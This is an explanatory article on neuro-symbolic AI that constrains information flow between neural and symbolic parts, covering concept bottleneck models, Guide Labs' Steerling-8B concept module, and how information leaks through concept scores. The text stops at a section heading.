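# Hybrid neuro-symbolic architectures that constrain information flow between learned and structured parts

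## Background: joining a neural network to a symbolic or causal part

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with components that people write explicitly as rules, logic or programs. For example, the chess program Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best today, combines a neural network with a tree of the moves that the rules permit. Some neuro-symbolic designs also limit what can pass between the two components, so that people can read, check and change it.

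The neural network is the *learned part* of such a system. Its behaviour comes from training, and no readable description of that behaviour exists. The *structured part* has explicit steps and can be a set of rules, a program, a causal graph or a proof checker. The two parts exchange information through an *interface*, which allows a certain set of messages. An interface is a *bottleneck* if all information used downstream has to pass through it and it lets only some information through.

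### Why a neural network is hard to read

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear step such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs match the examples. The lists of numbers between input and output are the network's internal representation, and nobody assigns a meaning to any entry. One entry may rise for wheels, overcast skies and the noise of a particular camera, while the concept "wheel" depends on hundreds of entries.

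Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's 2026 review of 273 studies, *Symbols and Neurons*, traces the difficulty to three features. A network's knowledge is spread across very many weights. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so the effects of a small change can be hard to predict. Networks also learn correlations that predict the right answer for a bad reason. For example, an X-ray classifier might rely on the label that one hospital prints on its films. Even a network's developers may not understand its choices. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move against Lee Sedol, David Silver, one of its creators, had no insight into the choice until much later.

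One response is to leave the network unchanged and explain it afterwards, usually by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour around a single prediction. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, object that such an explanation is an approximation and may not match what the network computed. Building a readable stage into the network avoids this problem, at least for the part of the computation that the stage covers.

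### Rules, programs and causal graphs

A rule in a structured part can be as simple as "if age is over 60 and the patient smokes, then risk is high", a toy example from Stan and colleagues. A small program can do the same job in steps, for example by starting a score at zero, adding two for fever and one for cough, and reporting illness if the score reaches two. Anyone can rerun the program and see which step produced the answer. Early expert systems worked like this, and MYCIN, a medical one, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. But these systems were brittle, because people had to write every rule in advance and cases kept arising that no rule covered.

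A causal graph is another kind of structured part. Its nodes are variables and its arrows run from causes to effects, so people can use it to answer "what if" questions that records alone cannot settle. Suppose storms follow on 80% of the days when a barometer's needle is low, and on 20% of days overall. Air pressure drives both the needle and the storm, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each and none between them. To find out what happens if someone pushes the needle down by hand, one deletes the arrow into the needle, sets the needle to low and follows the remaining arrows. The chance of a storm stays at 20%, but a model that had only learned to predict storms from needle readings would predict 80%. Setting a value by hand and observing what changes is an *intervention*, and people can intervene on the messages at an interface in the same way.

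### Ways of joining the parts

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems into six types in a February 2020 lecture, and most later surveys start from his list. The last column of the table describes the system in use, after training.

| Kautz's type | How the parts join | Example | Is there an interface to constrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out; everything between is neural | Language models | Only at the outer edges |
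| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network | AlphaGo | Yes, at each call |
| 3. Neuro; Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoner | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about images | Yes, at the handover |
| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Rules or a solver supply the training material for a network | A network that learns from problems an algebra program solved | No |
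| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Training builds rules into the network or its error measure | Logic Tensor Networks | No separate structured part |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A network contains or calls a symbolic reasoner | Agents that call a planner or solver | Yes, if the reasoner is a separate component |

The boundaries between the types are not fully settled. According to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Kautz first presented types 4 and 5 under one heading and later split them. For the last row, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports Kautz's view that no existing system had reached full integration, whereas Stan and colleagues include present-day agents that call solvers. Papers can also classify the same system differently. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) places DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that treats a network's outputs as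 uncertain facts, beside the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, list DeepProbLog with symbolic solvers that call a network, and Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, puts it among hybrids that do not divide into modules.

Limiting information flow between the learned and structured parts requires an identifiable place where messages pass between them. In the systems that Schmid calls unified, the network itself carries out the rules, so a separate symbolic module is unnecessary. Such a system may follow its rules very well, but it has no interface at which to restrict what passes. Mättas and colleagues describe the whole field as the engineering of interfaces. They include a system only if a network produces or obeys something with a defined structure, such as a query, a plan or a proof, and an explicit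 procedure executes or checks it. By that standard, a language model's written-out reasoning does not count as symbolic merely because it is in words.

Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose "symbolic seams", which are contracts for the interface between neural and symbolic parts, modeled on those in software engineering. A seam has four elements: the type of message that may come in, the type that may go out, a numbered version of the constraints in force, and a log format. At each crossing, the seam tests the incoming message against the constraints and returns an outgoing message, a status and a record of the evidence. Their example is a company assistant that starts workflows. When the company adds an approval rule, engineers issue a new version of the constraints and retest that boundary, without retraining the model or searching through its prompts.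 Schuler and colleagues present seams as design standards and concede that practical tools for them are still lacking.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems on four scales, which are reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The interfacing scale runs from a network's unlabelled lists of numbers, through graphs, causal models and natural language, to logic programs and then formal languages with a single unambiguous reading. The assurances scale describes how strictly a requirement is enforced. At the weak end, training does not impose the requirement. Further along, training penalises violations without ruling them out, or an added layer gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. At the strong end, the architecture makes a violation impossible. Chiatti and colleagues also find that interfaces often work better in one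 direction than the other. For example, a user can give new lemmas to AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and a proof checker confirms its results, but the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma.

### Narrow, legible and complete

Three properties of an interface are easy to confuse. An interface is *narrow* if few bits pass through it, *legible* if people understand the messages it carries, and *complete* if no information used downstream bypasses it.

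Take a car with a camera. A network looks at the picture and sends one message, "pedestrian" or "clear", to a two-line program that brakes on "pedestrian". The program receives nothing else. This interface is narrow, legible and complete, and small changes leave it with only one of the three:

- **Narrow only.** The message becomes an unnamed 0 or 1, which training has put to whatever use reduced the error. A second wire carries the network's last layer straight to the brakes. The official message is still a single bit, but nobody knows what it stands for, and the car may brake because of something on the wire.
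- **Legible only.** The network writes a page of plain English about the scene. The page can carry thousands of bits, and the second wire is still in place.
- **Complete only.** Engineers cut the wire, and everything passes through one list of 512 numbers. At 32 bits a number the list can hold 16,384 bits, none of them with a name.

Concept bottleneck models, which predict only from named properties such as a bird's wing colour, aim at all three together.

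Counting the bits in a message gives only an upper limit on what it conveys. The more exact measure is *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which gives in bits how much knowing one variable tells about another. It is the uncertainty about A before seeing B, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Let A be whether a pedestrian is in the road, with both answers equally likely, and let B be the network's message, with errors equally common in both directions:

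- Message always right: I(A; B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- Message right nine times in ten: I(A; B) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If the network swaps the two words, so that it sends "clear" exactly when someone is in the road, the car runs people over. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the formula doesn't depend on what the messages are called, and anyone who knew of the swap could recover the truth perfectly. A designer can therefore make an interface as narrow as they like without making its messages more accurate.

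### What an outsider can establish

*Capability* is how well and how widely a system performs its tasks. *Assessability* is how well an outsider can determine what a system will do, and why, from its parts and the messages between them. In a survey of 150 papers, Guo and colleagues divide auditing into three abilities that work well as the components of assessability.

*Checking*, or verification, means proving that a property holds for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Existing tools can prove that a small network in an aircraft always orders a turn when an intruder comes within a set radius. But the computation required grows exponentially with the network's depth and width, so these tools cannot verify large language models unless the models are heavily simplified first.

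*Tracing* means reconstructing the steps that led to a decision. Guo and colleagues want the computation itself to produce these steps, so an explanation written afterwards does not count.

*Correcting* means changing what the system does without retraining all of it. An operator might edit a rule or add a "shield", a symbolic filter that overrides unsafe actions before a learned controller can carry them out.

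They then rate five families of architecture:

| Family | Checking | Tracing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network feeds symbols to a reasoner | Low | High | High |
| Logical rules shape the network's training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Logic program takes a network's outputs as uncertain facts | Medium | High | Medium |
| Symbolic prover in charge, network suggests steps | High | High | Low |
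| Language model draws on an editable graph of facts | Low | High | High |

No family scores high on all three criteria. A prover rejects invalid steps, so the worst its network can do is fail to find a proof, but improving the network's suggestions means retraining it. In a pipeline from network to reasoner, an auditor can correct a wrong symbol by hand but cannot prove that the network will get the symbol right next time.

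These ratings are judgements, each supported by a few sentences of reasoning, and at least one looks generous. Guo and colleagues rate the language model with a fact graph highly for tracing because an auditor can see which facts it retrieved. But they also acknowledge that the model may ignore those facts and make something up, in which case the record shows what was available to the model but not how it reached its answer.

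### The argument for constraining the interface

Proponents of these designs hope to gain assessability by giving the system the right shape. Their argument needs three premises:

1. People can read the structured part.
2. Everything that matters to the output passes through the interface.
3. The messages mean what people take them to mean.

If the messages are readable and complete, an outsider can work out the output from the messages. For example, if the message is "pedestrian", the car brakes. If the messages' meanings are also accurate, the outsider can conclude that if there is a pedestrian, the car brakes. Regulators and passengers care about this second statement, which fails if readability, completeness or accuracy fails.

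Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form does not guarantee readability. Much depends on how long the rules are, how many conditions they contain, and whether their terms match ones the reader already uses. A rule book of ten thousand clauses is symbolic but too long for anyone to follow. They also found few studies with human subjects, so the claim that people understand a given structured part is usually an assumption.

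Completeness is a claim about how the parts of a system are connected, so engineers can in principle settle it by inspecting the whole system. Schuler and colleagues say their own seams make the declared interface checkable but do not cover all the reasoning downstream. A contract governs only the information that passes through the interface, so someone still has to check for paths around it.

The premise about meaning is the hardest to establish because it concerns the learned part, which is as opaque as any other network. Guo and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee a network will recognise a red wing in all lighting, or when someone has altered the picture to fool it. Proofs about the structured part do not help, since they take the messages as given. Mättas and colleagues caution more generally that a formal guarantee holds for a stated property under stated assumptions, and is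 not a claim that the system is safe.

Four questions bring out how a particular design stands on these points:

- **What may cross the interface?** The answer could be a yes or no, a set of named properties, a line of code or free text.
- **What enforces the limit?** A missing connection is much stronger than a penalty during training or an instruction in a prompt.
- **What can an outsider read?** This covers the structured part and the messages, and whether reading them allows checking, tracing and correcting.
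- **What is lost?** A limit on information can exclude something the task needed, though how much capability structure costs is in dispute: Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the view that scaling up neural networks is enough by itself.

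## Concept bottleneck models: predicting only from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. A neural network scores a list of properties named by people, called *concepts*, such as "has a black bill". A second, simpler predictor then predicts the answer from those scores alone. Researchers were already building image classifiers this way in 2009, but end-to-end models, which go from input to output with no readable stage in between, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method for turning an end-to-end network into a concept bottleneck model.

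### How the model works

The recipe is to resize one layer of the network so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and to add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. The layers up to that point form the *concept encoder*, g, and the layers after it form the *label predictor*, f. For a photograph x:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted species. The label predictor gets all its information about the photograph from the scores, but only the training penalty pushes each score to measure the concept it is named after.

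Each training example contains an input x, the right answer y and the right concept values c. Two losses, or error measures, guide the training. The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the right concept values, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- *Independent* training fits the encoder to the concept values, and separately fits the label predictor to the true concept values. The label predictor first meets the encoder's imperfect scores when the model is in use.
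- *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's scores, so the label predictor can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

Joint training approaches ordinary end-to-end training as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows very large. It is the only one of the three methods in which errors in the final answer can change the concept scores.

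### Correcting one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo with its bill in shadow. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model have three concepts and two species, with invented numbers. The encoder produces these scores:

- black bill: 0.8
- yellow bill: 0.2
- white belly: 0.9

The label predictor computes a weighted sum for each species and picks the higher one:

- Black-billed cuckoo: 4 × 0.8 (black bill) + 1 × 0.9 (white belly) = 4.1
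- Yellow-billed cuckoo: 4 × 0.2 (yellow bill) + 1 × 0.9 (white belly) = 1.7

The model answers "black-billed cuckoo", and the sums show that this answer depended on the bill color. A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is yellow sets "black bill" to 0 and "yellow bill" to 1. The totals become 0.9 and 4.9, and the answer changes to "yellow-billed cuckoo" without retraining.

An intervention changes the model's scores rather than the bird itself, so correcting a concept can help even if that concept doesn't cause the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted arthritis grade. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that people can use interventions to give hints as well as to fix errors. For example, a radiologist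 could tell the model that a bone spur is present before it processes the X-ray.

In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives a raw score for each concept, before it is converted to a probability. An intervention can't set that score to match a probability of exactly 1, because the score would have to be infinite, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they fed probabilities to the label predictor instead, interventions worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

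### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the design on bird photographs and knee X-rays. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and they used 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee dataset has 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The model had to predict arthritis severity on a four-level scale from an X-ray, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

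| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| End-to-end | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3. An end-to-end model has no concept scores, so its concept figures come from linear probes, simple predictors that researchers fit to the network's internal activations after training. Models trained to predict the concepts did so much more accurately than the probes.

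In bird species classification, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points compared with an end-to-end model. This slightly understates the loss, because the end-to-end model was not trained on the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted concepts as a side task but did not have to use them to predict the species. Its error rate was only 16.2%, and the bottleneck's accuracy was 3.7 to 8.1 points lower.

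On knees, all three bottleneck models had slightly lower average error than the end-to-end model, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. Koh and colleagues sketch an explanation for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. Let the input have d numbers and the model k concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the amounts of random noise in the concepts and in the answer. With plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

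((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this ratio is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. Swapping the two noise levels raises it to about 0.91. A short list of concepts can therefore save a lot of data, but only if the concepts are reliable.

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues used the recorded concept values in place of a human expert. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but it did best once all ten concepts were correct because its label predictor had learned from true values. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the relevant part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected.

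Two of the knee results are less encouraging. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, even though the model was about as accurate as before, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read the structured part, because a linear predictor is a list of weights and so is easier to interpret than a three-layer predictor, which is itself a small neural network.

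Koh and colleagues also tested the models on birds pasted onto different backgrounds. Each species had its own type of scene during training, and the researchers shuffled the scenes for the test. The end-to-end model misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models relied less on the background because species that share a concept had appeared against many different scenes in training. Koh and colleagues don't expect this benefit from every choice of concepts.

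### What the bird labels actually recorded

CUB became the standard test for concept bottleneck models, but results on it now look less impressive. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph was given that label, including those in which the wings were not visible.

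In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that each species has its own list of 112 concept values, shared by all its photographs, so the list identifies the species. These cleaned labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. An encoder that reported only what each photograph showed would therefore agree with the cleaned labels about 82% of the time, but the encoders of Koh and colleagues agreed about 97% of the time. To score that high, an encoder has to use cues to the species as a whole and mark the concepts typical of that species, whether or not they are visible.

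Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers using only the concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with more than 70% for widely used concept models. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image model may detect subtle differences that a yes-or-no label misses. But the gap is too large for the usual accuracy figures to prove that a model recognises birds by their listed features.

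The bird interventions have the same weakness. The "correct" values came from species-level labels, so each correction also gave the label predictor part of the species code. Koh and colleagues called these results optimistic at the time, because the results depended on the assumptions that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

The knee experiment avoided this problem because radiologists rated the concepts separately for each X-ray. It was also a favourable case, since radiologists use those same concepts to decide the grade, and for most tasks nobody has such a list of concepts.

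### When the concept list is incomplete

A concept list is *complete* if, once the concepts are known, the input reveals nothing more about the answer. In the notation of mutual information, where Y is the answer, X the input and C the concepts:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Suppose two equally common species have the same value for every listed concept but differ in leg colour, which is not listed. The photograph then contains one more bit of useful information than the concepts do. A model that predicts only from the concepts cannot distinguish the two species and will be wrong half the time, however good its encoder is.

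A longer list of concepts doesn't necessarily help. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and 112 yes-or-no concepts can hold up to 112 bits, but they may still leave out the information needed. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a list without "scales", which would make it hard to classify an animal as a reptile.

He also trained models on CUB with different numbers of concepts. Accuracy fell as the list got shorter, and it fell further for independent models than for designs that let extra information about the answer into the scores, a problem called leakage that the next section covers. Some newer methods save labour by generating the concept list automatically, but they still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

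*Concept embedding models* reduce the loss by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. A scoring function computes the concept's probability from its list. A person sees that probability, but the label predictor receives the full list. With 16 numbers per list, 112 concepts supply 1,792 numbers. To intervene, a person sets the concept's value, and the model swaps in the corresponding numbers.

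The drawback is that the visible scores no longer determine the answer. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from their concept scores, because some of the information about species was in the hidden numbers. Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept embedding models may be even harder to interpret than the original design for this reason. In the car example from the background section, the dashboard shows "pedestrian: 90%" while the brakes respond to a longer message that nobody can read.

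Another remedy is an *unlabelled side channel*. The label predictor receives the concept scores ĉ plus some extra numbers ψ(x) that are learned without assigned meanings, so its input changes from ĉ to (ĉ, ψ(x)). This can recover accuracy lost by predicting only from the named concepts. But Koh and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that the channel may also carry information about those concepts. If the cuckoo model had a side channel that also registered a black bill, the birdwatcher could correct both bill scores and still get the wrong species.

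Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers worry too much about this extra information. He argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a strict bottleneck can't fully explain the model's answers, and insisting on one loses accuracy and useful interventions. He proposes training models to be accurate when a person has set all the concepts, so that the extra information supplements the person's corrections without overriding them. Saralajew and colleagues agree that a gain in accuracy from extra information isn't always a defect, but say researchers must first find out where the information comes from.

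His argument is convincing for a radiologist who wants a good grade and the ability to correct it. It is less convincing for an auditor who wants to infer the model's behaviour from its messages, because part of the answer then comes from unnamed numbers.

### Concept layers in language models

Incomplete concept lists are a much bigger problem for language models, since no list covers everything people write about. Researchers began with text classification, where a short list can be enough. In one early design, Text Bottleneck Models, OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the concepts in each text and a linear predictor chose the category. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built the concept layer into the language model itself, with individual neurons representing each concept. They report that this method doesn't need GPT-4 to label concepts and works on classification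 datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also applies to text generation.

Generation usually requires a side channel. Concept Bottleneck Generative Models, a 2024 design by Ismail and colleagues, sends information through both named concepts and an unlabelled channel, and penalizes overlap between them during training. Guide Labs used a similar division in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token (a word or part of a word) it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand and to training data. Guide Labs published a long technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

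Guide Labs measured all the results below itself. It described the software release as inference-only, so outsiders could run the model but did not get its training code.

#### Where the concepts sit

Steerling generates text by filling in masked tokens, a block at a time. For each position, the main network produces a list of numbers, h. In an ordinary language model a final linear layer turns h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling inserts a concept module just before this layer, which splits h into three parts:

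h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts. The module gives each concept a probability, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results.
- û is the same kind of sum for unnamed concepts, which the model developed during training without labels.
- ε is the residual, meaning whatever is left over: ε = h − k̂ − û.

Since the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts, and people can rank the concepts by how much each contributed. In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the concepts that contributed most to the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

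Steerling-8B has over 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. At any position it uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The names are readable, but an automated pipeline produced them. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the list, and trained a classifier to label the rest of the text. People can also try to name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters.

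#### How much goes around the named concepts

According to Guide Labs, concepts account for 87.6% of the output and the residual for the rest. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named ones alone account for less. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions regardless of sign. If named concepts raised a token's score by 5, unnamed concepts lowered it by 5 and the residual raised it by 1, concepts would account for 10/11, or 91%, by this measure, although the net effect came entirely from the residual.

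Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the equations in the technical report don't support this. Adding the residual, h − k̂ − û, to k̂ + û gives back h, so when the model is in use, the final layer receives exactly what it would have received without the module. The module restricts information only during training, which randomly drops the residual (at a rate of 0.3 in the last phase) to discourage the model from relying on it.

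Guide Labs tried removing the residual so that everything would pass through the concepts, though most of them would still be unnamed. The model lost enough capability that the company kept the residual.

Steerling is therefore better described as a model whose last step can be broken down by concept than as a concept bottleneck model. The breakdown is useful because it is exact and comes from the computation itself, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at h. A commenter on the forum site GreaterWrong, in a post titled *Steerling-8B*, worried that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The linear final layer largely answers that objection for the last step, where a concept's contribution changes the scores. However, a concept's name may not describe everything its vector carries. Guide Labs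 acknowledges that a "sports" concept could also contain hidden information about gender.

#### Interventions and benchmark cost

To push Steerling towards a concept, people add the concept's vector to the main network's internal numbers at several layers before the module. This is less clean than setting a score at the interface, as in the cuckoo example, because the later layers can respond in unexpected ways. Guide Labs tested it on 72 concepts after the main training run, with a language model as the judge, and compared it with simply describing the concept in the prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 2:

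| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Describing it in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |

About a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such changes in training and added them to a later training phase. In a trial run, this raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19.

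The company says that on standard benchmarks, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It scored 46.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and 8.5% on the programming test HumanEval. But Steerling also differs from those models in its training data and in how it generates text, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept module reduces performance.

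A fairer test is to train pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the module. Guide Labs did this with smaller models and found that the module changed how quickly performance improved with computing power by a small, fixed amount, and the penalty showed no sign of growing. The largest run used about 250 times less computing power than Steerling. The small models also kept the residual, so the small penalty applies to a concept layer with a bypass.

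## Information that leaks through a concept layer

A concept score that people read as the answer to a question such as "Is the bill black?" can also carry information about the bird that has nothing to do with its bill. Researchers call this *leakage*. Leakage can make an interface misleading even if no information bypasses it, because the scores no longer mean only what their names suggest.

### How one score can hold a species

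A yes-or-no concept holds at most 1 bit. If the label predictor can distinguish 256 levels of a concept's numeric score, that score can hold log₂ 256, or 8 bits. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes about 7.6 bits, so a single score could encode the species.

Suppose the score for "black bill" is a whole number from 0 to 255, where 128 or more counts as "yes", and 80 of the 200 species have black bills. The encoder could give each of those 80 species its own score of 128 or more, and each of the other 120 its own score below 128. The yes-or-no answer would always be correct, but the score would also identify the species.

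A very simple label predictor could decode this. For each species, it would compute 2ts − t², where t is the species' level and s is the score. The right species always gets the highest value. At a score of 130, for example, the species at level 130 gets 16,900, while its neighbours at 129 and 131 each get 16,899.

Real training is unlikely to produce such a tidy code, but it can produce a rougher one. In the joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor receives raw scores. A raw score of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% and a raw score of 10 to 99.995%. For a bird with a black bill, the concept loss is below 0.007 at either score. The encoder can therefore vary the score between 5 and 10 with almost no effect on the concept loss, and joint training favours any variation that helps to identify the species.

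### The first evidence

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that learned concept representations encode information beyond their concepts. They attributed this to "soft" representations, which take a continuous range of values. The natural remedies did not fully work, so a person who interpreted the predictions through the concepts could still be misled.

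Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with an "oracle" that received the true value of that concept. If a concept's score contains only information about that concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle. The figures are root mean square errors in the arthritis grade.

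| Model | Lowest error with one concept | Highest error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. For the tenth concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle, so most of the information it used to grade the knee cannot have come from that concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

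They describe the sequential model as similar to the oracle, but its error was slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts, even though its encoder was never trained on the grades. One likely reason is that a soft score also reflects how obvious a feature is. A bone spur that scores 0.95 may be larger than one that scores 0.6, and larger spurs suggest more severe arthritis.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The highlighted area covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". They caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. But they also mention that the bird dataset labels concepts by species, which offers a simple explanation. An encoder that recognises the species can get the leg colour right without using the pixels that show the leg.

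### Measuring leakage

Leakage takes two forms. Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, C_j another concept, and Y the answer.

- *Inter-concept leakage* means that the representation reveals more about another concept than the true value does: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).
- *Task leakage* means that it reveals more about the answer than the true value does: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

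The right-hand sides allow for real correlations between concepts. If birds with black bills usually have black wings, an accurate score for the bill will also carry information about the wings, and that is not leakage. A *reasoning shortcut*, in which a concept takes on the wrong meaning altogether, is a separate problem.

Two published scores average these differences over all concepts, or over all pairs of them. The researchers who devised the scores report that they strongly predict how a model responds to interventions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs:

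| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

In one training run per design, concept embedding models leaked about twice as much as the standard design, while the energy-based model had almost no measured leakage. The energy-based model scored low only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore hard to interpret without also checking whether the model bypasses its concepts.

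Averages of this kind have another weakness. If a representation loses 0.3 bits about the answer because it misjudges its concept, and gains 0.3 bits from elsewhere in the picture, the difference is zero and the leak goes unnoticed. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

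I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Suppose two equally common species have identical concept values, but the scores identify the right one nine times in ten. The leakage is then 0.53 bits, calculated as for the pedestrian message in the background section.

To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their errors. They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates fell as the leak shrank in nearly all settings, but the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on joint models, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose.

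Makonnen and colleagues used no real-world data and did not check whether their measure predicts failed interventions. A low reading can also be misleading, because a classifier too weak to decode the extra information will underestimate the leakage.

### Sufficient but not minimal

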